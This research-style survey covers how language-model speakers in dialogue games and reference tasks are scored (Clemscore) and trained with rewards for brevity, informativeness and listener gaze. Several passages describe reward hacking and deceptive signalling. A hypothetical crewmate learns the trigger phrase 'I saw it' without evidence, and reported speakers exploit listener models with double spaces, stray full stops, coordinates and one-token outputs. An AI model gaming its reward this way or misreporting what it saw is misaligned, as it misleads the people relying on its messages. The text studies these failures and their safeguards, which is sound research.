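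Two agents can agree on a word and still use it wrongly. For example, two agents that both call brown baskets red could certify "red". Testing whether outsiders would understand the word requires one of the two agents to be an outsider. The procedure also certifies terms one at a time, so agents might agree on "high" and "risk" but disagree on "high-risk".

A trained speaker could also know what "I saw it" means and still write it when it saw nothing. Schoenegger and colleagues assume that agents answer honestly during the test, but even honest answers show only how an agent understands a term, not how it uses the term when a reward is at stake.

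### What Clemscore separates

Benchmarks need a single number to rank models, and some split that number into parts. *Clembench*, a collection of dialogue games for language models, uses a score called *Clemscore*. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program called the Game Master gives the players their instructions and passes messages between them. In Taboo, for example, one copy of a model gives the clues and another guesses.

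*Clembench* (2023) defines the score as

Clemscore = average percentage of games played × average quality ÷ 100

A game counts as played if the program doesn't abort it, even if the players lose. Quality is a score from 0 to 100 for performance in the played games. A low Clemscore can therefore mean that a model breaks the rules of interaction, plays badly, or does both.

Two results in *clembench-2024* (2024) show why it is useful to measure completion and quality separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 89.67 percent of its games with a quality score of 30.36, for a Clemscore of 27.22. A version of Llama 2 completed 41.19 percent with a quality score of 52.20, for a Clemscore of 21.50. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked higher because it followed the rules more reliably, although it performed worse in the games it completed.

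Separating completion from quality can also show what training needs to improve. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, completed 28.57 percent of its games with a quality score of 41.70, for a Clemscore of 11.91. If it had completed every game at the same quality, its Clemscore would have been 41.70.

The games a model completes may be the easier ones, so its average quality could fall if it completed more. In the version of the formula in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), average quality excludes any game the model never manages to play.

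A model's Clemscore can fall when it learns to complete a game it couldn't complete before. Suppose a benchmark has two games, and a model always completes the first with a quality of 80 but never completes the second. Its Clemscore is 50 percent of 80, or 40. If it learns to complete a tenth of its attempts at the second game but scores 0 in them, its average completion rate rises to 55 percent, but its average quality falls to 40 and its Clemscore drops to 22.

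Clemscore separates following the rules from doing the task, but its "quality" score measures how well the players did in the game, not how well they communicated. If one copy of a model gives a false or peculiar clue that leads another copy to the right word, the pair can still score well.

The benchmark also needs no reference answers, so new games are easy to create, but there is nothing to compare a clue with. Schlangen and colleagues report that people averaged 86.93 for quality on a set of these games, compared with 82.23 for o3-mini, then the best model on the leaderboard. These figures come from separate groups of players, so they don't show whether people could understand o3-mini's clues. The latest version of the software lets a person take one of the roles, so researchers could use it to test this.

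### Coverage of the five properties

The table shows which properties of a good message each measure can test. "Partly" means the measure covers only some cases or needs more information.

| Measure | Informative | True | Understood as intended | Clear to outsiders | No wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Causal influence | No | No | No | No | No |
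| Entropy and CORE | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Deleting or replacing a phrase | No | No | Partly | Partly, with an outside listener | Partly |
| New-partner test | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, for the partners tested | No |
| Questions about beliefs | Partly | Partly, if someone knows the facts | Yes | Partly, with an outside listener | No |
| Discrimination between near-copies | Yes | Partly, if someone knows the facts | Partly | Partly, with an outside listener | No |
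| Common-ground measures | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Certified terms | No | No | Yes, for single terms | Partly, with an outside agent | No |
| Clemscore | Partly | No | No | No | No |

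## Rewards and training setups that pay for more than success

Most of the remedies described so far leave the task reward unchanged. The KL penalty and seeded iterated learning keep a speaker near its original language, while the frozen crewmate and the averaged listeners change whom it talks to. A designer can also add a measure of message quality to the reward if it takes little compute to calculate. Researchers have tried rewarding brevity, informativeness and the effect of each word on the listener.

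### A cost on words

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* used a repeated reference game in which each of four pictures was the target five times. The speaker, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, wrote four candidate messages for each target, and a model listener guessed a picture after each one. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful message to every longer message and to every message that had led to a wrong guess.

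They also trained two speakers for comparison, one to prefer successful messages of any length and the other to prefer short messages whether or not they worked.

People then played as listeners. When the speaker had been trained on both success and cost, its messages about photographs became 41 percent shorter over a game, and success rose by 15 or 16 percent (the paper gives both figures). With tangrams, its messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent.

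The speaker trained on success alone was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 percent during a game. The paper's introduction says that this speaker's success increased over the game, but the results section says that it did not improve. By the last round for each picture, people responded significantly faster to the speaker trained on both.

The speaker trained on cost alone wrote short messages that didn't work. With GPT-5-mini as the listener, accuracy on photographs fell almost to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing among four pictures. The researchers did not test this speaker with people.

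None of the human listeners had trained with the speaker, so its higher success rate wasn't due to a private code. The speaker mostly shortened descriptions by reusing earlier words and dropping function words, as people do. In one game it stopped mentioning kites because two of the pictures showed them. Training never compared a message with those from earlier rounds, so the shortening within a game probably came from the listener's growing ability to understand brief descriptions.

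Wright and Suhr also found that a length penalty could shorten descriptions considerably with little loss of accuracy. When they subtracted 0.05 per token from the plain success reward used to train their photograph speaker, its descriptions fell from 19.7 to 9.5 words, while Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy as a listener fell only from 61.9 to 61.1 percent. They report this comparison only for Qwen2.5-VL, so it doesn't show how accurate human listeners would have been.

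A speaker that used the same word every time would fail in both of these games, but it might succeed in a hidden-role game. Suppose a crewmate can write either "I saw it, Red did it", which is six words, or a sixteen-word account of where it stood and what it saw. The listener ejects Red 90 percent of the time after the short message and 92 percent after the long one. If an ejection adds 0.50 to the speaker's reward on average, the expected reward is 0.45 for the short message and 0.46 for the long one. A penalty of only 0.002 per word lowers the long message's reward by 0.02 more than the short one's, so the speaker now does better with the short trigger phrase.

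Training on the shortest successful message would have the same effect. Whenever both messages led to an ejection, the speaker would learn to prefer the phrase to the full account. The paper on the repeated game describes a similar risk, in which an efficient model persuades someone to buy a product by leaving out important information about it.

### Time pressure instead of a charge

Sending a message can also lower the reward by taking up time. In *Over-communicate no more*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) compared this effect with a penalty for each message in a small maze. The speaker saw the whole maze and could send one of four symbols or stay silent. The listener saw either nothing or the three squares in front of it. Both agents earned a reward of 1 if the listener reached the goal within 100 steps, and each step reduced that reward by about 1 percent.

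In the version with time pressure, the listener received a message only if it gave up a move to ask for one. In the other versions, the speaker could send a symbol at every step, with or without a penalty.

| Cost of a message | Did pairs learn to reach the goal? | How much did they communicate? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | At every step |
| Fixed charge from the start | Few did so reliably | Less, in pairs that succeeded |
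| Charge that rose as training went on | Yes | Slightly less than with free messages |
| One lost move | Yes | Least |

When the listener could see the squares ahead, it asked for help an average of 2.06 times in the simplest maze, where the theoretical minimum without memory was two. It asked mostly at junctions, where it had to choose between left and right.

The fixed penalty for each message failed because it applied before the pair had developed a code. Speakers lost reward for each message and gained nothing from it, so they learned to stay silent. Starting with no penalty solved that problem, but by the time the penalty rose, the pairs had a working code and barely changed it. By contrast, a lost move lowers the reward only if the listener eventually reaches the goal, so a pair that can't yet find the goal loses almost nothing by experimenting.

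However, the comparison changed more than the type of penalty. The charges applied to the speaker, whereas the listener gave up the moves and chose when to ask. Some of the improvement may have come from that choice.

Kalinowska and colleagues measured success, route length and the number of messages, but they didn't test whether another listener could understand the symbols. Time pressure also wouldn't necessarily prevent trigger words. If crewmates had to stop their tasks to talk, they would have another reason to send a short message like "I saw it".

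### Utility, informativeness and complexity

A designer can reward a speaker for giving the listener information even when the task doesn't need it. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, trained agents to maximise

λ_U U(X, Y) − λ_I E[ d(X, X̂) ] − λ_C I(X; C)

X is what the speaker observes, C is its message and Y is what the listener does. U is utility, the reward from the task. X̂ is a reconstruction of the speaker's observation from the message, and d is its squared error. I(X; C) is the mutual information between observations and messages, which the paper calls complexity. The three λs are weights.

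If only λ_U is above zero, the objective is the usual task reward. Raising λ_I favours messages that describe the observation fully, whatever the task. Raising λ_C favours a simpler code with fewer distinctions. If only λ_C were above zero, the best speaker would say nothing.

The researchers tried this in a game where the listener had to move to a landmark that only the speaker could identify, and in a game of telling two colours apart. In both, a higher λ_I helped the agents learn faster. In the landmark game, a higher λ_C made the messages simpler but lowered the task reward. In the colour game, gradually raising λ_C made the agents merge categories, such as yellow and orange.

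They also compared the agents' colour categories with those of 110 human languages. To find a close match for each language, they had to vary the weight on complexity. This shows that the agents could divide up colours much as people do. However, the agents trained only with each other, and no person had to interpret their messages.

The accusation game shows how the weights affect a trigger word. Let X be 1 when the speaker's evidence is strong and 0 when it is weak, and let λ_U be 1. With the original listener, a speaker that matches its phrase to the evidence earns 0.40 from the task. The listener can reconstruct X perfectly, and the phrase carries 1 bit, so the total is 0.40 − λ_C. A speaker that always says "I saw" earns 0.45 and has no complexity penalty. The listener's best guess about X is then always 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, so the total is 0.45 − 0.25λ_I.

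The honest speaker does better only if

λ_I > 0.2 + 4λ_C.

Without a complexity penalty, a weight on informativeness just above 0.2 is enough to prevent the trigger word, but with λ_C at 0.1 the weight has to be above 0.6. The penalty applies to I(X; C), the same quantity that measures positive signalling, so it makes the trigger word more attractive. A designer who wants a simple vocabulary therefore has to reward informativeness more strongly.

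Rewarding informativeness doesn't guarantee that outsiders will understand the words, because swapping the two phrases would leave the reconstruction error at zero. The designer also has to decide which part of the observation the message should convey. If X contained only the culprit's name, a speaker could get the full informativeness reward while inventing all its evidence.

### Credit for words that guide the listener's gaze

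Plain REINFORCE gives every word in a message the same credit, including filler. Wright and Suhr tried to get a finer signal from where people look as they listen. They trained a version of Molmo to predict where a person would look after each word, using almost 17,000 eye-tracking recordings of people hearing descriptions of objects in photographs. On recordings it had not trained on, its predicted gaze ended on the right object 84.4 percent of the time.

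This gaze model then served as the listener while another copy of Molmo learned to describe objects. One of the rewards gave the t-th word

r_t = [ d(g_{t−1}, b) − d(g_t, b) ] / d(g₀, b)

where g_t is the predicted point of gaze after that word, g₀ is the starting point, b is the box around the target and d is distance. Suppose the gaze starts 100 pixels from a bowl. If the word "bowl" brings it to 40 pixels away and "left" brings it to the bowl, the words earn 0.6 and 0.4. A word that leaves the gaze where it was earns nothing.

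The table compares this listener with the ordinary copy of Molmo that pointed at objects. The figures are people's success rates and the average number of words.

| What earned the reward | Pointing listener | Gaze listener |
|---|---|---|
| Being on the target at the end | 86.0%, 18.1 words | 77.7%, 11.0 words |
| Reaching the target at any time | 85.0%, 24.4 words | 80.0%, 9.5 words |
| Words up to the first time on target | 66.8%, 2.0 words | 73.3%, 4.2 words |
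| Each word's movement towards the target | 73.9%, 4.4 words | 75.5%, 4.0 words |

Training the speaker with a reward for each word's effect on gaze shortened its descriptions by almost three quarters without lowering its success rate with people, which was 75.2 percent before training. The average time people took to find the object fell from 8.2 seconds to 5.1. But none of the rewards produced both the shortest descriptions and the highest success rate, and descriptions written by people still did better than those produced with any of the rewards.

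The same trade-off appeared in a closer analysis of 50 examples. Rewarding each word's effect on gaze cut unnecessary words from 13.4 to 3.3 per description but made more descriptions ambiguous. For a bowl of sauce, the speaker wrote only "Bottom-left". In pictures with several similar objects, people chose correctly 64.3 percent of the time with this speaker's descriptions, compared with 74.7 percent with those of the speaker trained only on success.

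A few human examples may work better than any of these rewards. When Wright and Suhr trained Molmo to imitate about 90 human-written descriptions, the listener model, Qwen2.5-VL, found the object 60.3 percent of the time from an average of 3.3 words. With the same listener, the best gaze-trained speaker reached 54.3 percent, using an average of 11.9 words. Further training with gaze rewards made the imitating speaker worse. Some of the test pictures came from the same collection as the human examples, which probably helped the imitating speaker, and this comparison didn't include human listeners.

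The gains also didn't carry over reliably to other models. With LLaVA-1.5 as the speaker, the reward for each word's effect on gaze lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 28.3 to 20.5 percent. The researchers kept the settings they had chosen for Molmo, so better tuning might have helped.

### Training general models on many games

A speaker trained on several games is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. *PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) turned the Clembench games into a training environment. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on seven games, including Taboo and Wordle, then tested it on new rounds of those games and on games it had not been trained on.

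They tried three training methods. In the first, the model imitated successful games played by many other models. The second added a step after this imitation, in which the model learned from pairs of replies to the same situation, one from a successful game and one from an unsuccessful alternative. In the third, the model played each round eight times, taking every role itself, and learned by GRPO from the benchmark's own quality score.

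The table shows Clemscores for the games, which combine completion with quality, and scores on two other kinds of benchmark.

| Training | Trained games | Unseen games | General questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.39 | 24.58 | 41.86 | 76.88 |
| Imitation | 40.11 | 22.53 | 29.95 | 67.25 |
| Imitation, then paired replies | 33.29 | 20.96 | 28.97 | 70.76 |
| GRPO | 24.89 | 33.92 | 41.52 | 76.67 |

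Imitation more than doubled the score on the trained games but made the model worse at everything else in the table. GRPO raised that score less, but it also improved play on unseen games and left the other scores almost unchanged. Completion on those unseen games rose from 54.5 to 67.4 percent and quality from 45.1 to 50.3, so the model improved more at finishing a game within the rules than at playing it well.

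Horst and colleagues argue that success in these games depends on language both players understand, so the score indirectly rewards it. That is true for the two players in training, but under GRPO they are copies of the same model, so they may understand clues that others would not. The model is unlikely to have learned only a code for particular games, because it also improved on unseen ones. The main results don't include a separate measure of message quality, such as whether people could understand the clues.

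*Acquire, Repair, Preserve* combined imitation with a more targeted repair. Its model, Qwen3.5-2B, first learned from 9,522 examples of successful play. It could then take part in most games but still made simple mistakes in Wordle, where a player guesses a five-letter word. In one round it correctly worked out which letters belonged where but then guessed the six-letter word "ringer".

The repair stage contrasted a valid guess with a faulty version of the same reply, such as one that repeated the previous guess or had too few letters. The final stage scaled back everything the model had learned by 15 percent to protect its other abilities.

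In the official evaluation, the model's Clemscore rose from 10.67 to 38.92 on the public games and from 13.41 to 41.17 on hidden rounds of familiar games, but only from 3.72 to 7.88 on unseen kinds of games. The model completed slightly fewer of those unseen games than before training, and Wordle variants accounted for 82.5 percent of the total gain across the unseen games where it improved.

The average score on other benchmarks barely changed, from 44.24 before training to 44.14 after, but some individual scores shifted substantially in both directions. One reasoning benchmark rose from 0 to 30.47, while instruction following fell from 68.52 to 51.85.

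The choice of comparison in training mattered a great deal. In an earlier attempt, the model learned from pairs of whole dialogue continuations instead of pairs of single replies. Its score on the development games fell from about 44 after imitation to 12.35. It had started writing introductory remarks that broke the required format.

The main evaluation again scored games and benchmarks, not the truth or clarity of messages. The repair stage could work automatically because a program can count the letters in a guess, but it's much harder to write a program that checks whether a clue is fair or an accusation is honest.

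### Keeping some measures out of the reward

Adding a measure to the reward also encourages the speaker to raise that measure by any available means. A speaker and listener rewarded for informativeness in the accusation game could learn to use a comma after "I saw" to mark weak evidence. The listener could then reconstruct the evidence perfectly, but a person would still read every message as an eyewitness report.

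Wright and Suhr found speakers exploiting their listeners in similarly odd ways. The speaker trained with the pointing listener and a reward for each word put double spaces in 53 percent of its descriptions, which the untrained speaker never did. The speaker trained with the gaze listener and a reward for ending on the target put a full stop partway through 54 percent of its descriptions, up from 19 percent before training. The researchers suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the object. Another speaker occasionally wrote only coordinates, which Molmo can interpret but people generally don't understand. When the researchers removed the KL penalty from one of the gaze-trained speakers, its reward eventually rose higher than before, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens.

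One answer to this problem is to keep some measures for evaluation only, because the speaker can't learn to exploit a test that never affects its training. In the photograph experiment, people were used only for evaluation. The speaker that produced double spaces ranked second of the eight with Qwen2.5-VL on a combined score for accuracy and length, but the spaces sometimes split words in two, which disrupted the synthetic speech that people heard. The speaker that ranked first with Qwen2.5-VL ranked fifth with people.

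A measure can lose some of its independence even if it is never part of the reward. The researchers had used the score from Qwen2.5-VL to choose between versions during development, so they were selecting speakers that suited that listener. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* gives a similar warning about public test scores. Across eleven competition entries, the public score correlated strongly with scores on hidden rounds of familiar games (r = 0.93) but only weakly with scores on unseen kinds of games (r = 0.30). Eleven entries are too few for a precise estimate, and the entries started from models of different sizes.

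For a hidden-role game, a designer could reward correct votes and informative messages during training and save two tests for the end. The designer would then replay rounds with and without the murder in view, and ask people what they believe after reading the messages. If the designer keeps changing the reward until a speaker passes both tests, the tests have become part of training, and the next speaker needs new ones.
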